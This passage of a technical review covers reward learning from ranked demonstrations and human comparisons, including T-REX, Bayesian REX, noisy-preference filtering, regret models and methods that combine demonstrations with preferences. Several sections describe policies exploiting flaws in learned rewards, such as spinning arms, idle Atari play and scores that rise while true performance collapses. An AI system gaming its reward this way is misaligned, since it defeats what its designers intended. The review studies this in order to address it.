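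The condition is much stricter than necessary. The operator who takes the plaza on 70 per cent of trips falls about 0.2 short of the best return, so even with d = 0 the condition requires reward errors below about 0.01. But if the program has the correct reward for the door, the robot beats her as long as the program's estimate of the plaza penalty is above 1.71, which allows an error of up to 0.29.

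A worse demonstrator is easier to beat, provided that her demonstrations don't also make the learned reward less accurate. The theorem holds however the program learns the reward, so it applies equally to IRL and gives no reason to prefer rankings. Designers also can't check the theorem's condition in advance, because it depends on the true reward and the best policy.

### Random behaviour in grid worlds

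Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) make a cleaner comparison with IRL in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, again uses the Bradley–Terry model, here to calculate a probability distribution over rewards from ranked demonstrations. They compared it with Bayesian IRL on 100 random six-by-six grids whose rewards depended on four features. The poor demonstrations were random moves, ranked by the true reward. The numbers below are the gap between the best possible return and the learned policy's return, so lower is better.

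| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, random behaviour | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random behaviour | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, optimal behaviour | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal behaviour ranked above random | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

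With 20 poor demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 and Bayesian IRL had a loss of 3.078. Ten or more ranked random demonstrations were as useful as the same number of optimal ones. When every demonstration was optimal, Bayesian IRL did better, because Bayesian REX could learn only that the demonstrations were better than random.

However, the test was very unfavourable to IRL. Random moves don't depend on the reward, so the demonstrations contained no information about it, and Bayesian REX learned everything from the ranking. Twenty demonstrations provide up to 190 comparisons, all correct.

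Both methods also assumed a β of 50. For Bayesian REX, this means the rankings are almost always right, which they were. For Bayesian IRL, it means the demonstrator chooses almost perfectly, so an action worth 0.1 less than the best is about 150 times less likely. With a β of zero, the right value for random behaviour, Bayesian IRL would have kept its prior belief instead of inferring a wrong reward.

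Brown, Coleman and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that uses "good" and "bad" labels for the top and bottom of the ranking. Its best loss with 20 demonstrations was 0.843, a large improvement but still far behind Bayesian REX. The experiment shows that accurate rankings can be very informative even when the behaviour is worthless, but not how well either method works when the demonstrator is trying to do the task and making mistakes.

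In five Atari games, policies trained on the average reward from Bayesian REX all beat the best demonstration. But the learned rewards again gave high returns to long games even when the play was poor. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing lasted almost 100,000 steps and scored zero, yet its predicted return averaged 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game.

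The distribution over rewards did reveal the problem, because the idle policy's predicted return at the fifth percentile was −1,557, far below that of any other policy. In Seaquest even this check failed, and the researchers had to add a recording of the idle policy to the bottom of the ranking.

### Later tests of demonstration quality

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They collected 100 demonstrations of each of five simulated tasks from partly trained agents, and also had non-experts land a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. They gave T-REX the demonstrations sorted into four quality levels. In a second version, they also gave it the features that the reward should depend on, such as speed and tilt.

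Their own method trains a policy to do better than each demonstration, by some margin, on every item in a list of costs. Like Syed and Schapire's method, it relies on designers knowing which features are bad. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Average demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with given features | GAIL | Shah, Agadakos and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
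| Cart-pole | 116 | 199 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 601 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 20 | 90 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | 173 | −569 | −310 | −254 | 193 |

The original T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of the five tasks with simulated demonstrators. GAIL, which uses no rankings, also did so in three. T-REX beat the best demonstration only in cart-pole. With human demonstrations of the lunar lander, it averaged −569, worse than the worst human attempt (−419).

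To vary quality directly, the researchers removed the best or worst 10 to 40 per cent of the simulated demonstrations and trained again. As the demonstrations got worse, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in cart-pole and did exceptionally well in HalfCheetah. In the other three tasks, the researchers' own method held up better than T-REX.

They did little tuning and were promoting a competing method, so I would treat the exact gaps with some caution. Their demonstrations also came from a single partly trained policy per task, whereas the original experiments used successive stages of an improving agent. I suspect this matters a good deal, because an improving agent gives the reward network a clear direction to extrapolate in. Human attempts differ from one another in less orderly ways, so they may not provide one.

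*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness when it tested D-REX on capture-the-flag between simulated teams of two boats. A person controlled one team by choosing behaviours such as "attack" and "guard", and won 47 of 50 games. The researchers cloned this strategy, made at least half of the clone's choices random, and ranked the resulting games by their share of random choices. The reward D-REX learned barely reflected which team was gaining the advantage.

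Crowley and colleagues identify two problems with how D-REX ranks short segments. One segment may show a boat defending and another a boat attacking, and it makes little sense to call either better. D-REX also requires the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one, which assumes that the situation improves over time. If both games end in defeat, D-REX can rank the closing moments of one above the opening of the other, when nobody had yet lost anything.

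Crowley and colleagues' method compares whole games at reduced resolution and discards pairs in which the noisier game had the better score. It also requires the final state to have a higher reward than the starting state after a win, and a lower one after a loss. The resulting reward followed the score much more closely, but using the score gives up D-REX's main attraction, which was not needing it. They did not train a policy on the new reward. The real boats they raced on the Charles River used the cloned policy, and had one win, one loss and one draw.

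The original claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Accurate rankings can help a policy outperform poor demonstrations, sometimes by a wide margin, but the improvement isn't reliable, and the few tests with human demonstrators had mixed results. The experiments don't establish that ranking methods beat IRL in general. Kim and colleagues' counterexample shows that incomplete rankings can favour the wrong behaviour, and no experiment gave the same flawed human demonstrations to both T-REX and an IRL method that estimates people's mistakes.

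*TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX to learn a reward from a ranked part of a fixed dataset, then applies it to the rest. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including failed attempts. It combines comparisons between trajectories with labels of an expert's progress through a task. Failed attempts are hard to give progress labels, but people can still say that a success was better. Adding comparisons made the model better at distinguishing successful from suboptimal trajectories, even when it had trained only on expert demonstrations.

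## How wrong or misleading comparisons damage the learned reward

Many of the rankings in those experiments came from the true score, so they contained no mistakes. People make mistakes when they compare, and some kinds damage the learned reward much more than others. A program can also learn the wrong reward when people choose by a different rule from the one it assumes, or even when all their answers are correct.

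### Random errors and consistent bias

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot prefers clip A to clip B 90 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this means that A's return is higher by log 9, or 2.2. If slips of the finger reverse 15 per cent of her answers at random, A wins

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

of the comparisons, and the inferred gap falls to 1.3. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a preference of p into p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. As long as ε is below one half, this stays above 50 per cent whenever p does, so the program still infers the right order. But it gets the sizes of the gaps wrong, and the largest gaps shrink most.

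| True preference | Preference after 15% flips | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Designers who know the flip rate can undo the distortion by building that rate into the choice model. Christiano and colleagues do this by allowing for random answers, with a flip rate of 5 per cent.

Random errors also make each answer less informative. If a fraction ε of the answers are flipped at random, a program needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers to tell apart two clips of nearly equal quality. That is about twice as many at a flip rate of 15 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

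Suppose the camera angle hides the pedestrians whom the robot forces aside in the plaza. The owner sees only that the plaza delivery is quicker, and picks it 70 per cent of the time. The program infers that the plaza route is better by 0.85 when it is actually worse, and further answers only increase its confidence in this error. IRL made the same mistake with the operator who crossed the plaza out of habit.

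### Mistakes in T-REX's rankings

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX on Hopper. They took the nine worst demonstrations, randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking, and counted how many of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX performed fairly well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were wrong. But swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality. Moving the worst demonstration near the top would probably do more harm for the same number of wrong pairs.

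They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. They labelled each pair by the majority of six answers and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "not sure". In the main text, they report that the remaining labels were 63 to 88 per cent accurate, although their full results include a lower figure for Enduro.

| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
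|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, again counting the best of three training runs. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of success, since T-REX failed in Pong with labels that were 80 per cent correct but succeeded in Beam Rider with only 63 per cent correct. However, Beam Rider is a weak test because a policy rewarded only for staying alive did even better. Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence that T-REX can learn from imperfect human rankings.

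### Simulated imperfect teachers

T-REX learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, but in systems like that of Christiano and colleagues, the policy keeps producing new clips for people to compare, so a wrong answer can also affect which clips they see next. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark for such systems, with simulated teachers who answer imperfectly in different ways.

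| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher summed reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two scores are close |

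In a clip of 50 steps, the myopic teacher places more than half the weight on the last seven.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' system and PEBBLE, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first trains the robot to explore widely, and it recalculates the reward for all past experience whenever the reward estimate changes. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers even led to better results than the oracle, which always answers correctly.

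The result for the stochastic teacher is surprising, because its errors follow exactly the model built into the programs. Such errors reveal more about the reward than perfect answers do when data is unlimited, but with a limited number of comparisons they apparently hurt learning more than they helped. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one fault, whereas a real person might be short-sighted, careless and inconsistent at once.

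### Filtering doubtful answers

Later methods try to find the wrong answers and remove or correct them. Most rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer with a high Bradley–Terry loss early in training, meaning that the reward model gives it a low probability, is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

*RIME* (2024) introduced a filter of this kind, which keeps the unsurprising answers for training and reverses the most surprising ones. *Preference VLM* (2025) applies the same idea to answers from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It accepts answers below a lower threshold of surprise, reverses those above an upper threshold, and sends a random sample of the rest to people, as far as the budget allows.

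A single reward model may keep reinforcing its own mistakes, so *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three. Each model selects the 60 per cent of answers in a batch that best match its predictions, and the next model trains on them. The method also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. With 40 per cent of answers reversed, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on three robot-arm tasks.

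Separate tests on pressing a button show where that success came from. At the same error rate, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging answers between models raised success to about 40 per cent, and one demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. So at very high error rates, the method still depends heavily on someone who can perform the task, a requirement that preference learning was supposed to remove.

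On a hammering task, the exchange raised the share of correct answers in the training data from 60 to about 80 per cent. If the remaining errors were random, the smaller, cleaner set would contain about five times as much information about close pairs. This estimate is probably too high, because the filter leaves in the wrong answers that the models rate as likely to be correct.

Instead of filtering, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough reward that is available before training, and use comparisons to learn a correction:

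reward = prior reward + learned correction.

The correction must lie between −1 and 1, which limits how far wrong answers can shift the reward. The table gives success rates for pressing a button.

| Prior reward | 10% of answers reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by hand | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned by IRL | 46.5% | 28.8% |

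The prior rewards helped a great deal, but success still fell sharply when the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent. In a separate test without wrong answers, robots trained on a prior alone succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time. At the 15 per cent error rate, the comparisons may therefore have added little to the better priors, or even made them worse.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't try to identify false answers and makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. The paper argues that an earlier approach, which blends pairs of answers to create more training data, spreads false answers through the dataset.

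### Errors that follow a pattern

Filters work poorly when errors are consistent. In the example with the badly placed camera, the program learns to predict that people will choose the plaza, so the 30 per cent of answers that favour the streets fit its predictions worst. If the filter removes them, a misleading preference of 70 per cent becomes unanimous. Filtering can also exaggerate correct preferences. When people choose the better clip 78 per cent of the time, their answers show a moderate gap between the clips, but removing the other 22 per cent makes the gap look enormous.

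Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME's filter on errors that depend on the clips. They simulated teachers who err more often when two clips look alike, when the robot's joints exert very different forces, or when the reward model can't separate the clips. The table shows the average return over five runs with 30 per cent of answers wrong.

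| Robot | Random errors | Errors tied to joint forces | Errors on pairs the model finds closest | Errors on pairs that are both alike and close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 216 | 195 | 156 |

Results often varied by more than 100 between runs, so small differences mean little. Patterned errors generally did more damage than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. At an error rate of 10 per cent, patterned errors led to lower returns than random errors in 83 per cent of the tests.

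Li and colleagues reversed every answer for the closest pairs, so their teacher reliably picked the worse clip. This is harsher than the errors of people who can't tell two clips apart, who would be right about half the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make errors like these to future studies.

RIME was also compared with three methods that have no filter, using eight kinds of error at several rates. It failed to come first in 94 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75 per cent of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against the filter.

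The error rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of the learned reward, because some patterns of error do less harm than others. When Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to judge a pole-balancing task, 46 per cent of its answers were wrong, yet the policy achieved a return of −201. With the same share of random errors, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly affects the reward.

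### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

An answer can look like an error because the program misunderstands how people choose. The usual model assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips. Knox and colleagues suggest that people consider how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available, a quantity called regret. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

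regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the best return achievable from a state onwards.

Suppose the delivery robot starts five steps from the door and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches it, without discounting. One clip shows two steps towards the door and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the door, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we replace each return in the Bradley–Terry formula with minus the regret, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

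When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues measure each decision by its expected return. Buying a lottery ticket then has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, whereas the summed reward is higher if it wins.

They proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policy, even in three cases where comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to do so, which are when people make no errors, when trips vary in length, and when each clip shows a single step. Regret is zero exactly when every decision in a clip is optimal, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are best in each state. In the earlier gamble between losing 10 and winning a prize, if the prize is 11, people who judge by regret prefer a clip of the risky action to one of the safe action, even when the risky action loses. They prefer the safe action if the prize is 9.

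But this guarantee requires people to recognise the best decision in every situation, whereas comparisons were appealing partly because people can judge behaviour without knowing how to solve the task. Regret also makes the computation harder, because the program has to work out the best return from each state whenever its reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues approximate that return using feature counts calculated in advance for a set of policies.

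In a study of how people choose between clips, participants learned to direct a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. The final dataset excluded people who had misunderstood the task and contained 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Even when the difference in summed reward was the same, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

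| Model of choice | Average loss on new answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but it still left much of what they chose unexplained. These losses correspond to giving the answer people actually gave a probability of only about 57 per cent under the regret model and 54 per cent under summed reward.

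The regret model also led to nearly optimal policies more often when the program had fewer than about a hundred answers. With roughly 180 or more, both models always did so. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which without them did worse than random behaviour. The participants had also learned the rewards and practised the task, which would make good decisions easier to recognise.

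Cao and colleagues likewise say that people don't judge clips by return alone. In a small test, they showed five volunteers each clip's summed reward, only as a rough guide. With 400 answers in total, their method learned to open a window faster than PEBBLE did. Because the volunteers could see the rewards, the test doesn't show how reliable unaided judgements would be.

If people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, it will learn a reward of 0 for each optimal step and minus the regret for every other step. In the door example, this is the true reward with potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. But comparisons of equally long clips still don't determine the constant that the fit adds to every step's reward. A step back followed by a step forward has a total regret of 2, so if the constant is more than 1, the robot can collect reward forever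 by moving back and forth.

### Correct answers that teach the wrong reward

A program can learn the wrong reward even if every answer is correct and the choice model is right. One cause is causal confusion, in which the program relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the goal is to reach a coin that is always on the right during training. A program may learn that the goal is to run to the right, and will then fail when the coin is elsewhere.

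Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem with three simulated robot arms. One had to reach a target, one had to feed a person and one had to scratch an itch. The researchers generated good and bad behaviours by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy. They compared these behaviours using the true reward and trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

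| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the spinning was far faster than anything in those data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. The spoon had nearly always approached from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed distance, d, instead of its size, |d|. When the spoon is 5 centimetres in front of the mouth, −d and −|d| are both −5, but when it is 5 centimetres behind, −|d| is still −5 and −d is +5.

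These failures come from the learned reward, not from poor reinforcement learning. In every task, the bad policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In the reaching task, for example, the bad policy scored 45.0, while the much better one scored 3.4.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. Suppose a learned reward is right about 999 kinds of behaviour and greatly overrates one other. If all kinds are equally common, a random pair includes the overrated one only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the reward predicts at least 99.8 per cent of comparisons correctly. But a policy trained to maximise the score will choose the overrated behaviour every time. This is called over-optimisation of a learned reward, where the score keeps rising as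 training continues while the true return falls or stays poor.

Tien and colleagues then looked at what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the feature that misled it, distance to the mouth, is relevant to the task. In one version of the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent when information about the food was left out of the reward network's input. Reinforcement learning with the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information.

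When the researchers simulated noisy, short-sighted or mistaken teachers, accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high but the policies got much worse. Some networks that scored 99.5 per cent on these comparisons produced worse behaviour than others that scored 98.5 per cent after training on less data.

More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch helped a great deal. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too.

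A more promising remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Once the arm starts spinning, the program can show people a clip of the spinning beside one of the arm reaching for the target. Christiano and colleagues' system does this, but Tien and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of such methods.

### Which faults of IRL return

Comparisons most clearly avoid the problem that clumsy demonstrators cause in IRL. An operator who can't steer round tight corners can still recognise a good delivery. If people judge by summed reward, the program also doesn't need a model of how they plan, so their false beliefs about the map can't distort the fit as they did in IRL. But if they judge by regret, those beliefs can distort it again, because their answers depend on what they think the robot could have done.

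Consistent bias is as serious a problem for comparisons as it is for demonstrations. Comparisons also don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling what someone wants from its opposite. Someone who reverses 15 per cent of her answers chooses each clip exactly as often as someone with the opposite reward who reverses 85 per cent. To rule out the second person, the program has to assume that people usually pick the clip they prefer. This seems safer than assuming that they can perform a long task well, but the answers alone can't confirm it.

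A reward fitted to comparisons is as unreliable for behaviour that nobody has compared as an IRL reward is in situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it could be almost anything. But a program can request comparisons of unfamiliar behaviour once the policy has produced it, without waiting for a demonstrator to encounter the same situation.

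## Using demonstrations and comparisons together

People can compare only behaviour that some policy has already produced, and an untrained policy may produce nothing worth comparing. A delivery robot that moves at random rarely reaches the door, so most pairs of clips would show it wandering near the depot. One demonstration shows the robot how to reach the door, but may reveal little about how much delay the owner would accept to avoid the plaza. A few well-chosen comparisons can show this. Demonstrations can also save time, since Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

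### When two sources leave less ambiguity than one

Skalse and colleagues proved (Theorem 4.1) that two sources of data leave less ambiguity together than either does alone if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. This is because the combined data rule out every reward that either source rules out.

Optimal demonstrations and error-free comparisons can meet this condition. The earlier examples needed comparisons to show which of an action's possible outcomes was better, and a demonstrator's choice to show whether a sure outcome was worth more than a gamble.

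With unlimited data and a known β, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations would add nothing to Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories, because the comparisons already settle everything about the reward that the demonstrations could, and more. Skalse and colleagues caution that, in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward. Neither optimal demonstrations nor error-free comparisons can show whether the reward has been multiplied by a positive constant or changed by potential shaping.

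Real data are limited, however, and people make mistakes. The case for combining demonstrations and comparisons therefore depends mainly on how much human time it saves and whether one source can correct the other's errors.

### Demonstrations as a starting belief

One design treats demonstrations as a rough first guess about the reward and refines it with comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, called their version DemPref. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. The program adds up the feature counts Φ of all the demonstrations and starts from the belief

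b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · ΣΦ),

where β_D reflects how reliable the demonstrator is. Each answer then multiplies the belief in w by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer.

Suppose the delivery operator takes the streets once, with discounted counts of 0 for the plaza and 0.729 for the door. The starting belief leans towards rewards that value the door but is evenly split on whether she likes or dislikes the plaza, because the formula omits a normalising term that would account for the other routes she could have taken. The omission makes the belief easy to compute, and comparisons can supply the missing evidence about the plaza.

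Bad demonstrations can push the starting belief far in the wrong direction. If the operator crosses the plaza on three trips out of habit and β_D is 1, a plaza weight of 0.5 becomes about 20 times as probable as a weight of −0.5. With a door weight of 0.8, cancelling that out would take six answers in favour of the streets.

Palan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. One demonstration plus ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving a robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for the car. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm.

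In another experiment, letting people replace a demonstration helped more when the demonstration was poor. The experiment compared ordinary DemPref with a modified version that kept the demonstration as an option in every question and replaced it whenever the person preferred a new trajectory. Both versions were tested with the best and worst of 100 simulated demonstrations. With the worst one, ordinary DemPref needed about 20 comparisons in the landing task to match what the modified version achieved in ten. With the best one, it needed about 15.

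Fifteen people then used a keyboard to teach a real robot arm to reach a target without hitting a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. These amounts had given similar accuracy with a simulated teacher, but participants thought the robot did the task better when trained with the combined method, and they preferred to use that system. In a new layout, the robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the target, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

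Many participants struggled with the controls, which probably explains much of the difference. But nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed. Participants also didn't find the combined system significantly easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

The 2019 system looked for questions whose answers it couldn't predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that a choice between two identical clips fits that standard perfectly, even though the answer provides no useful information. Their program instead chose questions by how much information it expected the answers to provide, and stopped when no question was worth the burden of answering it, such as the time required.

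They also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better questions after seeing it. Their proof holds for a single question. For several questions, they assume that picking the most informative next question each time produces the most informative series, which isn't always true. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly.

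### Imitation followed by comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to train the policy rather than to form a belief about the reward. They first trained a policy to imitate recordings of an expert playing the game. The policy then went through the same cycle of comparisons, reward fitting and further training as in Christiano and colleagues' system. An extra term in the training objective favoured the expert's actions in states the expert had visited.

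Ibarz and colleagues tested the method on nine Atari games, mostly with simulated annotators who knew the true score. Demonstrations helped most in games where a policy rarely finds points by chance. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

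The expert played Enduro relatively poorly, and policies learned the game better without the expert's demonstrations. These demonstrations slowed learning, but the trained policies still exceeded human performance in every condition.

In some runs, the program created extra comparisons by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the early policy. This helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, which are hard to explore, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall.

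The comparisons had to continue as the policy improved. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new policy on a finished reward without further comparisons, the policy exploited flaws in the reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. They found no such lasting exploitation when comparisons continued during training. This result supports collecting comparisons during training more strongly than the preliminary test by Tien and colleagues does.

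### Using a demonstration to weight the steps

A comparison shows which clip is better but not which moments made it better. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to guess. Their method, SPW, finds the expert's most similar state and action for each step t of a clip and measures the distance dₜ between them. The step's weight is

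wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₜ′/τ),

where τ sets how strongly the weights favour steps that resemble the expert's. The program then fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces each clip's summed reward with the weighted sum Σ wₜrₜ. If a clip has three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 0.7, their weights are about 77, 18 and 4 per cent.

This rule has an obvious weakness. If a person rejects a clip because the robot drops a box, the drop probably looks nothing like the demonstration, so the rule gives it very little weight. It puts most of the blame on the steps where the robot behaved like the expert.

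Gao and colleagues nevertheless got good results on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using one demonstration from a trained policy. All the methods learned from fixed recordings and couldn't try new behaviour. The table shows the success rates with 200 comparisons, averaged over the eight tasks.

| How the method uses the demonstration | Average success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 42% |
| To train the policy before learning from comparisons | 41% |
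| To train the reward before learning from comparisons | 31% |
| To create extra comparisons, with the expert as the winner | 45% |
| To weight the steps within clips (SPW) | 69% |

Training the policy by imitation first made no difference here, although it had helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. A likely reason is that a policy restricted to fixed recordings doesn't need help reaching useful states. The researchers adapted the competing methods to this setting themselves, so other adaptations of those methods might do better.

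With 200 comparisons from real annotators, SPW succeeded 56 per cent of the time at closing a box and 70 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole. The better of two competing methods succeeded 19 and 40 per cent of the time. None of these tests used a poor demonstration, which could do a lot of harm because SPW would then give the most weight to steps that resemble the demonstrator's mistakes.

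### How many demonstrations a preference method needs

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) replaces human comparisons with automatic ones. Its method, PGPG, starts with a policy trained by imitation that succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. It records 500 of the policy's attempts and measures how far each has progressed through the stages of a demonstration, in order. The score for a segment of an attempt is the progress at its end minus the progress at its start. If there are several demonstrations, PGPG uses whichever gives the highest score. It labels the higher-scoring segment in each pair as better, discards pairs with close scores, and trains the policy on the remaining labels without fitting a reward.

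Luu and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations in the data for this further training. In the Lift task, the robot picks up a cube; in Can, it moves a drinks can to a bin; and in Square, it fits a nut over a rod.

| Demonstrations in the further training | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| 0 | 32.7% | 64.7% | 51.3% |
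| 40 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 56.7% |
| 120 | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |

The policy improved on Can and Square even when this data contained no demonstrations. On Lift it seemed to get worse, but the three runs varied enough that chance could explain the drop. On two of the tasks, 40 demonstrations were nearly as good as 120.

"None" is a little misleading, because the automatic labels still relied on 10 to 40 reference demonstrations. The experiment also varied the number of demonstrations, not their quality. The original recordings came from operators of mixed skill, but the researchers chose the shortest recordings as references, which probably favoured the more skilled operators.

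A further test with a large pretrained robot model shows how much the starting policy can matter. With five demonstrations and 20 attempts per task, Luu and colleagues raised average success on ten household tasks from 50.5 to 72.1 per cent. But all 20 attempts at putting two coffee pots on a stove had failed, and ranking those failures apparently wasn't enough to teach the policy how to succeed. Success on that task stayed below 4 per cent.

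### Imitation and preferences in language models

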